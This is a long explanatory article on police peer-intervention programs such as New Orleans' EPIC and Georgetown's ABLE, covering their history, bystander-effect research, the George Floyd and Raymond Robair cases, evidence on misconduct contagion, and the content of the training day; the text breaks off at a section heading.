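# Police peer-intervention programs: how officers are trained to stop colleagues' misconduct, whether it works, and what AI developers could take from it

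## What peer-intervention programs are and where they came from

Police peer-intervention programs train officers to stop colleagues who are doing harm or are about to, and to accept being stopped themselves. The best-known American examples are EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous), which the New Orleans Police Department developed in the mid-2010s, and ABLE (Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement), a national program that grew out of EPIC and that Georgetown University's law school has run since 2020. Both are based on the claim that ordinary officers can learn to confront a colleague. Other workplaces, including AI companies, have a similar need, because an employee may see a colleague or an executive do something dangerous or forbidden.

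### Intervening, reporting and refusing

Peer intervention is verbal or physical action by an officer or other employee to stop or correct a colleague of any rank, before or during misconduct or a mistake. It is one form of active bystandership, which means stepping in to prevent harm that one witnesses. Jonathan Aronie and Christy Lopez, two lawyers who helped create both programs, take their definition of a bystander from the psychologist Ervin Staub. In *Keeping Each Other Safe* (2017), they count as a bystander any witness who is in a position to know what is happening and to act. An officer who arrives after a beating has ended is therefore too late to intervene, though he may still have misconduct to report.

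Most interventions are small. Staub wrote in HuffPost that a single word or a hand on the shoulder may be enough to stop an officer who is turning abusive. In an example that a training official in Washington, D.C., gave the COPS Office (the Justice Department's office for community policing), an officer tells an angry colleague "I got this" and sends him to talk to a witness.

A killing in New Orleans shows the difference between peer intervention and reporting. A jury found that on July 30, 2005, Officer Melvin Williams beat and kicked Raymond Robair, fracturing his ribs and tearing his spleen. Williams's partner, Matthew Dean Moore, who was two months out of the academy, did nothing to stop him. The two officers left Robair at a hospital, claiming they had found him under an overpass and not mentioning the beating, and Robair died. Peer intervention would have meant Moore stopping Williams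 during the beating. Telling the doctors the truth would have been reporting, which might also have prevented the death. An expert testified at the trial that doctors would probably have saved Robair if they had known of the injury. Williams was sentenced to 21 years, and Moore to five for obstruction and lying to the FBI.

Reporting normally happens later than intervention and goes to a third party, such as a supervisor or the internal affairs unit. Whistleblowing takes the matter past the people in charge to a regulator, a court or the press. Refusing an order keeps the refuser from taking part but leaves the superior free to find someone more willing. For example, an officer who declines to help pin a man to the ground is refusing, while one who tells his colleague to get off the man's back, and pulls him off when the colleague does not move, is intervening.

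The programs deliberately separate intervention from reporting. Georgetown Law's slides introducing ABLE (2021) list internal affairs, discipline and reporting among the things ABLE is not about, and the official in Washington told the COPS Office that an officer need not report a successful intervention if nothing improper happened. This makes the training easier for officers to accept, but it also means that successful interventions may leave no record to count. Staub's own idea of active bystandership is somewhat broader. He thinks it should include refusing to cover up any kind of misbehavior by a colleague, according to *The Code of Intervention*, Douglas Starr's feature for the Boston Globe Magazine.

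### Moral courage as something to teach

Moral courage means acting on a moral judgment despite expecting personal harm, such as ostracism or a lost career. An officer with the physical courage to run toward gunfire may still find it very hard to tell a sergeant to stop. *EPIC Ethical Policing Is Courageous*, the New Orleans Police Department's web page for its program, includes a line credited to Mark Twain saying that physical courage is common but moral courage is rare.

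Aronie and Lopez treat intervention as a skill that officers can learn, as they learn to apply handcuffs or use a firearm. They concede that few people could muster "the extraordinary moral courage required" without training and a supportive culture, and they conclude that departments should supply both. If they are right, departments can do more than try to hire people who already have moral courage. FBINAA, an association of graduates of the FBI's National Academy and one of ABLE's partners, goes further in its *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement Project*, which presents the claim that intervention can be taught as settled by years of research and experience.

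Peer-intervention programs might make officers braver, so that they are willing to risk more to do the right thing. Or they might make intervening easier and less risky, by teaching officers words that do not humiliate a partner and ensuring that the department will back them afterwards. The founders mostly argue for the second approach. Aronie told Starr that the aim was to give officers skills and tactics "to make it easier to intervene." On this reading, the programs mainly reduce the moral courage an officer needs, and rules that protect officers who intervene matter as much as the class does.

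EPIC's designers aimed it at officers who would like to do the right thing if they knew what it was, knew how to do it and felt safe doing it. They did not expect to reach officers who will always hide behind the code of silence, the informal norm against reporting or opposing fellow officers, and left them to the disciplinary system. To suggest that the first group is large, Aronie and Lopez cite a national survey of more than 8,000 officers, 84 percent of whom said that officers should have to intervene when they believe a colleague is about to use unnecessary force. That figure measures approval of a rule, not how many officers would step in, and Aronie and Lopez also observe that most people intervene far less than they think they do.

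Citing Staub's research, Aronie and Lopez also make the stronger claim that merely learning about active and passive bystanders makes a person more likely to act. They say this persuaded EPIC's designers to stop trying to solve every problem at once. They offer no police data for the claim, and testing it properly would require looking at what trained officers do on the street.

### Staub's research and the California training

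Staub's interest in the subject began in his childhood. In 1944, when he was six and living in Budapest, his family's nanny, Maria Gogan, hid him and his sister with a Christian family while the Nazis rounded up Jews. He left Hungary at 18, after Soviet troops crushed the 1956 revolution. He earned a doctorate at Stanford and later taught at Harvard and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At Stanford he met Perry London, a psychologist who studied Christians who had rescued Jews, and he began to run experiments on what leads people to help others.

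In one of Staub's experiments, children who were drawing heard a crash and a moan from the next room. Young children jumped up to help, but by sixth grade the impulse had almost disappeared. The older children had learned the ordinary rules but not when to break them, and they explained that they thought they should keep working or weren't sure they had permission to leave. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Life Devoted to the Science of Goodness*, this finding led Staub to coin the term "active bystandership."

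By Starr's account, the experiment that most influenced Staub's police work placed a subject in a room with one of Staub's assistants. Both heard a crash and sounds of distress next door. When the assistant dismissed the noise, about a quarter of the subjects went to help. When the assistant said it sounded bad but stayed seated, about two-thirds went. When the assistant said it sounded bad, told the subject to go and look, and left to find the experimenter, every subject went.

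Staub concluded from this that a bystander's words can define an event for everyone else present. But the last version changed several things at once: the subject heard an interpretation, received an instruction and became the only person left in the room. The subjects also had nobody to oppose, whereas a police officer who intervenes has to stop the person doing the harm, who may be a friend or a superior. Staub's studies of genocide, which come closer to that situation, led him to believe that people who do harm take onlookers' silence as approval, and that small acts of aggression therefore grow when nobody objects.

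Staub's chance to apply these ideas to policing came in 1991, when four Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King, a Black man, while 17 other officers stood by and a bystander filmed them. A city inquiry led by the attorney Warren Christopher, known as the Christopher Commission, found repeated use of excessive force. Accounts differ on who recruited Staub. History News Network's *The Holocaust Survivor Hoping To Change American Police Culture* says the Christopher Commission did, while Georgetown Law says it was the state's Commission on Police Officer Standards and Training. Starr writes that Staub first spoke to an inquiry and that state officials then asked him for a course.

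Staub presented the course in July 1992 to a committee of civilians and police. He recalls that it went well until he said role-playing would be essential. "I don't do role-playing," a captain answered, and the committee never called Staub back. In Georgetown Law's milder account, the standards commission recommended a course for all officers, California chose to run it internally, and the extent of the training remains unclear. Neither account includes field results. When New Orleans took up the idea two decades later, it had a curriculum and a theory but no record of how either had worked on officers.

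### New Orleans and the making of EPIC

Mary Howell was the link between California and New Orleans. She was a civil-rights lawyer who had spent decades suing the New Orleans police and had also represented police whistleblowers. Howell was a friend of Staub's and had a copy of his training. She had seen earlier reforms follow each crisis and then fail.

In 2011 the US Justice Department published the results of a long investigation of the New Orleans police. The *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that "basic elements of effective policing," including clear policies, training and accountability, had been missing for years. The investigators found failures at every stage of handling force, from training to the reporting and review of incidents. The city and the Justice Department then negotiated a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement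 that obliges a police department to reform. The court approved it on January 11, 2013, according to the *NOPD Regulations*. The monitor describes the 492-paragraph decree as the most extensive of its kind in American history at that time.

Howell saw the decree as a chance to do more than sue. She took the idea of training active bystanders to Lopez, then a Justice Department official working on the case, and the decree came to require peer-intervention principles in recruit, supervisor and use-of-force training, and in dealings with people in mental-health crises. Aronie and Lopez call it the first decree with a provision on how to keep another officer from committing misconduct. Existing training and accountability measures had dealt mostly with the duty to report misconduct after it happened.

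The decree contained only a few paragraphs on the subject, and the superintendent appointed a working group to turn them into a program. Its members were patrol officers, supervisors, commanders and outsiders, including Howell, Staub, the psychologist Joel Dvoskin and a community activist who called himself a very unlikely member of any police working group. Aronie also took part. Police Magazine's *New Orleans (LA) Police Department* adds that the department sought out its harshest critics, some of whom had been in litigation with it.

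Most of the officers in the group arrived suspicious. They thought that EPIC was another way to discipline them, that it would make them inform on one another, and that the department backed it only because of the decree. Aronie and Lopez call all three beliefs incorrect, but the third had some basis. The decree did require training of this kind, although the department later did more than it had to.

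The group designed EPIC to address the suspicions. The program imposed no new obligations and only reminded officers of legal duties they already had. The training began with scenes that officers recognized, such as a visibly frustrated partner walking up to a driver at a traffic stop, before moving on to serious violence. Staub's California course had presented intervention as a way to improve relations with the public, and the New Orleans version added that an officer who steps in may save a partner's career. Starr says EPIC also won acceptance where the earlier course had not because the department's own members played a leading role.

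Sources give different starting dates for EPIC, probably because they refer to different stages. The department says it introduced the program in 2014, the year Howell brought it the California material. Aronie and Lopez say implementation began in 2015. Starr says the whole department, from recruits to the chief, began training in 2016, the year usually given for the launch. By the time Aronie and Lopez published their article in 2017, more than 70 percent of the officers had taken the course. The monitor's final report describes EPIC as the first department-wide active-bystandership program in the country.

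### From EPIC to ABLE

For several years the idea spread by word of mouth. New Orleans officers lectured to other departments, and a few, including those in Asheville, North Carolina, and Charleston, South Carolina, adopted peer intervention. In May 2020, a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, and three other officers failed to stop him although their department's policy already required them to intervene. The murder sharply increased demand for peer-intervention training. Aronie told the COPS Office that more than 100 agencies asked for the program within two weeks. Some wanted only slides to read to their staff.

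That summer, Staub and other members of the EPIC team built a national version under Georgetown Law's Innovative Policing Program, in partnership with the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Aronie described it to Starr as "EPIC 5.0." It included more of the science, more real cases and more practical tactics, and agencies had to accept a set of standards to join. Georgetown Law's *Police Departments Across Country Embrace Active Bystandership to Prevent Harm* (2020) announced the first 34 agencies on September 29, 2020. They included the police of Baltimore, Boston, Denver and Philadelphia and the statewide academies of New Hampshire and Washington. Mastercard and Verizon helped fund the program. Georgetown trains instructors who then teach their own colleagues, which allowed the program to grow quickly. About a year later, it had accepted more than 140 agencies in the United States and three in Canada.

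Georgetown Law's *ABLE Agencies*, updated on December 5, 2025, lists 432 agencies with 3,169 certified instructors and more than 170,000 officers. Starr puts the number of American police forces at 18,000, so ABLE has reached roughly one in forty. Its member agencies are large, however, averaging nearly 400 officers each. In several states the program now spreads through organizations that pool risk for local governments, including one in California, where Staub's first course had stalled.

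These figures measure membership, so the 170,000 includes all officers who work at ABLE agencies, whether or not they have taken the course. According to Georgetown Law's *Program Standards*, neither the university nor its partners evaluate or certify agencies as meeting the program's guidelines. An agency on the list may have changed its culture or may have done little more than hold the classes.

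New Orleans still takes part in ABLE, though its police department is no longer under court oversight. On November 19, 2025, Judge Susie Morgan ended the consent decree at the joint request of the city and the Justice Department, after finding "substantial compliance," as Axios reported in *Judge ends 12 years of federal oversight for NOPD* (2025). Department and city leaders now decide whether to keep the training. The monitor warned in his final report that some police agencies build on their reforms after federal oversight ends, while others revert to their old ways.

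### The founders and their other roles

That monitor was Aronie, whom the federal court in New Orleans appointed in August 2013 and who held the post until the decree ended. Starr writes that the Justice Department assigned him. This is wrong, and the error matters because a court-appointed monitor answers to the judge, not to either party. Aronie's job was to assess whether the police were meeting their obligations, which included training in peer intervention. During the same years, he sat in the working group that designed EPIC. He is also a partner at Sheppard Mullin, which helped found ABLE, and Georgetown Law's *ABLE* lists him as chair of the program's board of advisors. In his final report to the court, he recommended that New Orleans continue and expand EPIC and ABLE, and use its place in ABLE to promote the program locally.

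Lopez was a deputy chief in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division from 2010 to 2017, where she led investigations of police departments and negotiated consent decrees. Howell brought her the idea of a training requirement while she was there. She then moved to Georgetown, where she co-directs the center that runs ABLE. In 2014, Howell brought the training to Michael Harrison, the New Orleans superintendent. Harrison later led the Baltimore police, one of the first departments to join ABLE. He and Staub both became members of ABLE's board.

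Much of what outsiders know about EPIC's origins thus comes from people who wrote the requirement, designed the program, judged the department's compliance or went on to run the national version. These roles are not hidden. The 2017 article declares no conflict of interest, but its author notes give both writers' official posts, and ABLE did not yet exist. Their closeness is an advantage for the history of the program, since they were present when officers voiced their objections.

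Aronie and Lopez are less reliable guides to whether EPIC works. They admit that the fall in the use of force in New Orleans could not be credited to EPIC alone, because the department was changing its policies, training and cameras at the same time, but they still conclude that the program "is working." Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project*, a page on a randomized trial now in progress, more cautiously describes rigorous evidence of changes in officers' behavior as limited. The trial should help, although the university behind it also owns the ABLE trademark.

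## Why officers fail to stop a colleague

The designers of peer-intervention training believe that most officers who see a colleague doing harm disapprove of it, but that features of the situation keep them from intervening. Aronie and Lopez call these features inhibitors. Some affect witnesses of any emergency, and social psychologists have studied them since the 1960s. Others come from police work, where the witness and the wrongdoer wear the same uniform and may have to save each other's lives.

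### From noticing to acting

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began to study bystanders after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964 and the press reported that 38 neighbors had watched and done nothing. Later researchers have questioned that account, but the work it prompted still shapes the field. Latané and Darley divided intervention into five steps. *Empowering bystanders*, a 2026 article on academic bullying, lists these steps and the obstacles at each. A witness has to notice that something is happening, judge that it is an emergency, accept personal responsibility, decide how to help, and then do it. A distracted witness misses the event. One who sees other people looking calm may decide that nothing is wrong, and one who assumes that somebody else will take charge may wait. Even a witness who accepts responsibility may not know what to do, or may lose his nerve.

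Failure at any one step is enough to prevent an intervention. An officer may see that a suspect is in danger and feel responsible, yet do nothing because he doesn't know how to tell a sergeant to stop. In practice, the steps also affect one another, since an officer who dreads confronting a colleague has a motive to decide that the situation is not so bad.

Latané and Darley's smoke experiment dealt with the second step, judging whether there is an emergency. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When two of the experimenters' assistants sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one subject in ten reported it. Eight other groups consisted of three real subjects, and someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups. If each subject had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone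 would have done so in about 98 percent of groups. Psychologists attribute the difference to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the seizure experiment, which dealt with responsibility. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with recorded voices that she believed were other students. One voice had mentioned being prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and call for help. The student could not hear what any other listener was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people she thought were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room and tell someone.

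| Witnesses, including the subject | Subjects | Responded before the seizure ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one witness responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the third. If each witness helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* witnesses helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each student was far less likely to act when she thought others were listening, but there were also more people who might act, and by the end of the seizure the two effects almost cancelled out. Having more witnesses mainly delayed help. After 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance. When an officer is restraining someone who cannot breathe,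 a delay like that may be fatal.

Students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, afraid both of doing nothing and of making fools of themselves. Personality measures, including authoritarianism and a sense of social responsibility, did not predict who would respond quickly. This is consistent with the view that intervention depends on circumstances a department can change. However, the groups were small, and students only had to walk down a corridor and tell an assistant, not confront someone causing harm.

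### Why most public conflicts draw a helper

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, found that bystanders usually step in during public conflicts, whereas many people concluded from the research above that crowds do not help. The study used surveillance footage of 219 conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centers of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander intervened, for example by gesturing for calm, blocking one of the parties or pulling an aggressor away. The rate did not differ measurably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 percent.

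These figures are stronger evidence against the popular story than against the experiments. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people at a typical scene still did nothing. The researchers also defined intervening broadly, including comforting a victim after the blow had landed, and they counted anyone outside the original pair as a bystander, including friends of either party. They counted attempts to intervene whether or not these ended the conflict.

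Philpot and colleagues excluded incidents in which the police were present at the start, so they did not observe how often people try to restrain an officer, or how often officers restrain one another. A crowd of strangers also has an advantage over a patrol, because when 16 people are watching, only a few need to be willing to intervene. A patrol officer may have only one partner, and if that partner does nothing, there may be no other officer to act.

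When Melvin Williams killed Raymond Robair in New Orleans, Matthew Dean Moore was the only other officer there, so he could not have assumed that another officer would step in. That assumption may help explain why 17 officers stood by while four others beat Rodney King, but it cannot explain why Moore did nothing. Explaining inaction by a lone witness with a clear view requires looking at his relationship with the officer he would have to stop.

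### What police work adds

Williams was Moore's field training officer, the experienced officer who supervises a recruit fresh from the academy. Rank makes intervention harder in any hierarchical organization. Aronie and Lopez cite a survey in which 40 percent of clinicians said they had kept quiet during a patient's care rather than question a colleague known for intimidation. They also cite Robert Besco, a retired airline pilot, who collected 16 plane crashes in which junior crew members had noticed serious problems with the captain's performance. Those crew members had got past the first steps of Latané and Darley's model. Informal standing matters too in police departments, where an admired officer with no supervisory rank may influence what others dare to say as much as a sergeant does.

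Officers also depend on one another for their safety. Any officer may need help in a fight from a colleague he has never met, and one who has embarrassed a colleague may wonder how quickly that help will come. Long shifts and hostility from the public strengthen the bond. Michael Quinn, a former Minneapolis training sergeant whom Aronie and Lopez quote, compares publicly confronting a fellow officer to "testifying against your spouse." Yet loyalty doesn't ensure that officers will protect each other. In a study of police suicide, colleagues said they had felt unprepared to step in with coworkers they believed to be impaired. If officers hesitate to help a friend who is putting himself at risk, they will probably find it even harder to protect a stranger he has arrested.

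Officers may also have little sympathy for the stranger, who may have run, fought or spat at them a minute earlier. Staub's research describes how people who watch someone suffer and do nothing tend to ease their discomfort by thinking less of the victim, and an arrest gives officers a reason to do so. An officer who arrives in the middle of a struggle may not know whether the suspect has reached for a weapon, and the colleague who got there first may believe that force is necessary even if it looks cruel to the new arrival. Some incidents end before anyone could intervene. Foot chases and struggles with people resisting arrest leave the least time to think, and Aronie and Lopez observe that they are also among the incidents most likely to produce misconduct.

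The best-known figures on the code of silence come from a national survey of 925 American officers, which David Weisburd and colleagues published through the National Institute of Justice in 2000. About 52 percent agreed that it was not unusual for an officer to turn a blind eye to a colleague's improper conduct. Sixty-one percent disagreed that officers always report serious criminal abuses of authority by fellow officers. About two-thirds thought that an officer who reported misconduct would probably get the cold shoulder, but only 17 percent considered the code of silence an essential part of the trust that good policing needs.

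The gap between the last two figures suggests something like the smoke-filled room experiment. Many officers may privately dislike the code while assuming their colleagues will enforce it. The survey is old, and its questions were mainly about reporting, which officers tend to resent more than a quiet word at the scene. It also asked officers about their colleagues, whom they may have judged too harshly.

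British police officers may have made the same misjudgment after a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 people in 1989. The police altered witness statements to hide their own errors. *Concerted Collusion*, an article on institutional cover-ups, describes television interviews in which low-ranking officers spoke of their misgivings about what the force had done and their fear of retribution if they exposed it. The article explains their compliance partly by the "Abilene paradox," in which each member of a group wrongly believes that the rest disagree with him and so doesn't object. Officers who agree to such interviews may not be typical. Their fear of retribution is also easier to believe than their misgivings, because people looking back have reason to remember more doubt than they felt.

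Fear of retaliation is also common outside policing. *Hear, See, Do (Nothing)?*, a 2025 review of research on how employees respond when a coworker is mistreated, lists reprisal from the offender or the organization, career damage and social isolation among the reasons people stay passive. Some employees also expect speaking up to achieve nothing or make matters worse. Aronie and Lopez call the fear "particularly rational" for police officers, because departments have a long history of punishing those who report or try to prevent misconduct. They think women and minority officers may feel it more sharply, since many already have to prove that they belong.

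People are poor judges of how they would behave under such pressure. *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes a milder variant of the famous obedience experiments, in which an experimenter asked students to write a message urging friends to join a plainly harmful study. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group of students, fewer than 4 percent predicted that they would comply and about 65 percent said they would report the experimenter to an ethics committee. Of the students who actually faced the request, 77 percent complied and 9 percent reported him. Darley and Latané's subjects who thought others were listening were also unaware of the effect this had on them, and said it had made no difference to what they did. An officer who says he would pull a partner off a handcuffed man may be sincere and still be wrong, and officers who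 feel sure of themselves have little reason to practice.

### The killing of George Floyd

Trainers most often cite the death of George Floyd on May 25, 2020, which cameras recorded from many angles. Minneapolis police were arresting Floyd over a counterfeit bill. Derek Chauvin knelt on his neck for nine minutes and 29 seconds while Floyd lay handcuffed and face down, repeatedly saying he could not breathe. J. Alexander Kueng held Floyd's back and Thomas Lane held his legs. Tou Thao stood between them and the sidewalk, facing the bystanders. Chauvin had served for 19 years and had trained Kueng, while Kueng and Lane were in their first days as full officers.

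In *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025) combined 12 videos from body cameras, phones and street cameras, transcribed all audible speech, and sorted the bystanders' verbal attempts to help by form. In just under 12 minutes, eight bystanders, all strangers to Floyd and to each other, made 205 such attempts, 177 of them directed at the officers.

The bystanders most often made what the researchers call assessments, which are judgments about Floyd's condition or the officers' conduct. There were 65 of these, compared with 47 commands, 43 questions, about 20 statements of fact and nine outright insults. As Floyd's condition worsened, the bystanders said that his nose was bleeding, then that he could not breathe, then that he was unresponsive, and finally that he was dead. They usually began with facts and assessments and moved on to questions and commands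 when the officers did not answer. Levine and colleagues attribute this sequence to the imbalance of power. Civilians have no recognized right to command police officers, so they relied first on what they could see and know.

The officers hardly engaged with the bystanders. Chauvin answered twice, Kueng once and Lane three times, and all but one of these replies concerned where the bystanders should stand. Thao replied 49 times. Much of this was crowd control, but he also gave the bystanders a different account of the scene, saying that Floyd was in trouble because he had taken drugs and that a man who could talk could breathe. Donald Williams spoke up more than anyone else. When he stepped off the sidewalk after more than two minutes of objections, Thao moved toward him and Chauvin drew his pepper spray. None of the bystanders tried to pull the officers away.

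Ignorance therefore explains little of the officers' failure to intervene, because everyone close to Floyd had heard him say he could not breathe, and bystanders kept pointing out signs that he was dying. The speed of events also explains little, since the restraint lasted more than nine minutes and Floyd was already in handcuffs. Thao's remarks fit the second step of Latané and Darley's model better, because he explained the emergency as an ordinary arrest and blamed Floyd for it.

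Lane got further: according to the criminal complaint against Chauvin, he asked, "Should we roll him on his side?" Chauvin replied, "No, staying put where we got him." Lane said he was worried about "excited delirium," a disputed diagnosis that police then used for people in extreme agitation. Chauvin answered that this was why they had Floyd on his stomach, treating Lane's medical concern as a reason to continue. Lane later brought up Floyd's position again, and Kueng checked for a pulse and said he could not find one, but the officers still did not move.

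Levine and colleagues count five times when Lane took up a concern that bystanders had just voiced. Four followed bystanders' assessments. The fifth came after Genevieve Hansen, an off-duty firefighter, told the officers to check for a pulse, and Lane asked his colleagues whether they had found one. Lane let the matter drop each time, after the others ignored him, Chauvin rejected what he said, or Kueng failed to support him.

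The researchers conclude that the bystanders briefly influenced Lane, and that assessments may work better than commands because they challenge police authority less openly. The first claim is plausible but hard to establish from timing alone, since Lane was holding Floyd's legs and could have noticed the same things himself. The second depends on five remarks by one officer, and assessments were the most common form of intervention anyway. There is also no comparable recording of an arrest in which bystanders spoke up and the person survived.

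The bystanders repeated themselves, changed their approach and issued 44 commands to the officers, but the officers saw them as a crowd to manage. Lane wore the uniform and was close enough to act, but he asked permission from Chauvin, his superior, which left the decision with Chauvin. Once Chauvin said no, Lane could only obey or openly defy him. He had no intermediate step ready, such as announcing that Floyd had no pulse and that he was going to turn him over. Kueng might have strengthened Lane's position by agreeing with him aloud. In Staub's experiments, what a companion said strongly affected whether people acted, but Kueng had to weigh Lane's doubts against the confidence of Chauvin, who had trained him.

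Nobody can say whether a firmer demand from Lane would have saved Floyd, or whether Chauvin would have given way without force. But Lane's case weakens the idea that officers fail to intervene only because they do not see or do not care. It also shows a limit of written rules, since the Minneapolis duty to intervene, in force since 2016, did not cover what a rookie should do after his senior had refused. Levine and colleagues would also train officers to talk with the people watching and treat them as a source of information about a person's welfare, training they find missing from both EPIC and ABLE.

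### Does misconduct spread among officers?

The founders of peer-intervention programs also claim, more broadly, that officers learn what they can get away with when their colleagues stay silent. If so, misconduct should spread between officers. Researchers have looked for this in personnel and complaint records and have reached different conclusions.

The strongest evidence that misconduct spreads between colleagues comes from London. In *Causal Peer Effects in Police Misconduct* (2019), Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart followed about 35,000 officers and staff of the Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014. Officers who work together may have similar records because they share supervisors and neighborhoods, or because they were alike to begin with. To isolate the influence of peers, the researchers used the changes in an officer's peers that occur when people move between groups.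 They estimated that a 10 percent rise in peers' past misconduct led to an 8 percent rise in an officer's own later misconduct. This is a large effect, but the estimate assumes that moves between groups do not coincide with other changes that affect an officer's record, such as a harder assignment.

Studies in Chicago suggest the same thing, though their design is weaker. Marie Ouellet and colleagues (2019) linked officers named in the same complaint. They found that officers were more likely to face excessive-force complaints when a larger share of the colleagues they were linked to had a history of such complaints. But officers named together have often worked the same shifts in the same districts, and this method misses ties between officers who work together but have never been named in the same complaint.

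In *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (2022), Simpson and Kirk avoided that problem by using Dallas records of which officers had responded to the same 911 calls. These records show ordinary contact between officers, whether or not anyone complained. The study found little sign that working alongside colleagues with a record of misconduct made an officer more likely to commit it later. The results may differ from London's because of the cities, what each department records as misconduct, or the methods. Answering calls together may also influence officers less than belonging to the same team.

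Peer intervention can work without contagion. An officer who pulls a partner away from a handcuffed man has prevented harm even if neither of them influences the rest of the department. But contagion affects how much good each intervention does. If the London estimate holds elsewhere, stopping one officer early also protects the people his colleagues would have gone on to mistreat, and a program that reached only some officers could improve the behavior of the rest. If Dallas is more typical, the benefit is probably limited to the incident itself.

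## Teaching officers to intervene and to accept intervention

If rank, doubt and loyalty keep officers silent, training has to give them something to say and a reason to expect that colleagues will accept it. ABLE's basic course tries to do both in one day. Georgetown Law designed it for 25 officers and two certified instructors. It has seven and a half hours of instruction, and departments can split it into two four-hour sessions. Instructors first take their own 20-hour course, and they may not certify others. Georgetown Law's *ABLE Program Standards* cap classes at 25 to 30 people and require every officer to take a two-hour refresher each year. Denver's transit police, who are adopting ABLE in 2026, have the same schedule, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit.

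Georgetown recommends putting officers of different ranks in the same class so that they can practice correcting a superior. New Orleans does this too. In *EPIC training is about officers helping officers*, Jacob Lundy, who ran the program in its early days, says mixing ranks shows everyone that the whole department is getting the same training. But a rookie whose lieutenant is in the class may be less frank about why he keeps quiet.

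### The training day

The course has six parts. The times below come from the Los Angeles Police Department's course outline, *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE)* (2023), and the module titles come from Georgetown Law's slides for the full day, *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement* (2021). The last column is inferred from what each part contains.

| Part | Time | What officers do | Inhibitor it mainly addresses |
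|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 45 min | Discuss loyalty and three case studies | Belief that loyalty means backing a colleague whatever he does |
| What is it? | 45 min | Learn what the program covers and how it differs from discipline | Suspicion that the program exists to catch officers |
| What's in it for me? | 30 min | Discuss stress, suicide, lawsuits and lost careers | "Not my job" |
| Why does it work? | 2 h 45 min | Guess the results of four experiments and list their own inhibitors | Deference to rank; assuming that others will act or that nothing is wrong |
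| When and how do I intervene? | 2 h 45 min | Learn and rehearse tactics | Lack of skill; fear that a colleague will reject the intervention |
| What's next? | 30 min | Review what the department has promised | Fear of retaliation |

Instructors begin with a loyalty that officers already feel. They ask what an officer does when a colleague calls for backup, and then whether the answer changes if he dislikes that colleague or has never met him. The answer on the training slide is "You go!" The instructors then argue that the same duty includes stopping a colleague from doing harm. In Kaste (2020), *New Orleans Police Program Aims To Stop Police Misconduct, Reduce Burnout*, Lisa Kurtz, who helped run EPIC, told NPR's correspondent that loyalty means keeping a fellow officer from doing wrong, not protecting him afterwards.

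The experiments include Darley and Latané's staged seizure and Staub's study of what a companion says about a cry for help. In a third, by Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students crossing a campus to record a talk passed a person in distress. Of those in little hurry, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. The fourth is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 62.5 percent of subjects kept giving what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. According to the slides, a superior in policing seldom orders an officer to hurt someone, but his mere presence may discourage the officer from objecting.

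Officers then write down what would stop them from intervening, and only afterward see the experts' list. Georgetown's list includes fear and rank, along with two less obvious inhibitors. An officer may want the wrongdoer to face the consequences, or may think he has made too many mistakes himself to correct anyone.

The longest practical module has three steps: Notice, Decide and Act. Officers learn to watch themselves and their colleagues for rapid breathing, narrowed vision and a failure to hear, and they practice slow breathing. Instructors also show a graph in which both the harm and the difficulty of stopping it rise as an incident goes on, so the best time to act is before anything has happened. For the last step, officers learn to distract a colleague with another task, address the behavior directly, or delegate the intervention to somebody in a better position to make it.

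Trainees analyze videos of real or staged incidents. The Baltimore Police Department's *Introduction to Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC)* (2020), an eight-hour lesson plan adapted from New Orleans, includes a clip of an officer arguing with a young suspect who is goading him. A lieutenant tells the officer to step away, but he is too agitated to hear. Another officer puts a hand on his shoulder, and he backs off with his hands raised while others take over. The clip shows that a spoken order can fail, even from a superior.

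Georgetown's slides include four role plays, and the last two let officers practice escalating. Afterwards, instructors ask the intervener how he decided when to act, the recipient what made the intervention easier to accept, and the observers what they noticed. Los Angeles scheduled only two role plays, one about a colleague's changed behavior and one about a falsified report. In both, a few people acted out the scene while the rest watched (the "fishbowl" format), so in a class of 25, many officers could finish the day without practicing an intervention aloud.

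Georgetown Law's *Training Materials* lists a theme for each yearly refresher: health and wellness for 2022, early intervention for 2023, new research for 2024 and decision-making for 2025. The facilitator guide to Georgetown Law's *2024 Reinforcement Module* (2024) sets aside 30 of its 120 minutes for role plays and closing. Much of the rest covers experiments, including a variation on Milgram's in which two people posing as fellow subjects refused to continue, one after the other. Only 10 percent of the real subjects then went on to the maximum shock. This variation is a better model of a police scene than the original because it shows how an officer's open refusal might help a hesitant colleague beside him. The guide is weaker where it treats a brain-scanning study as evidence of biological inhibitors, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone helped.

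### From a question to taking over

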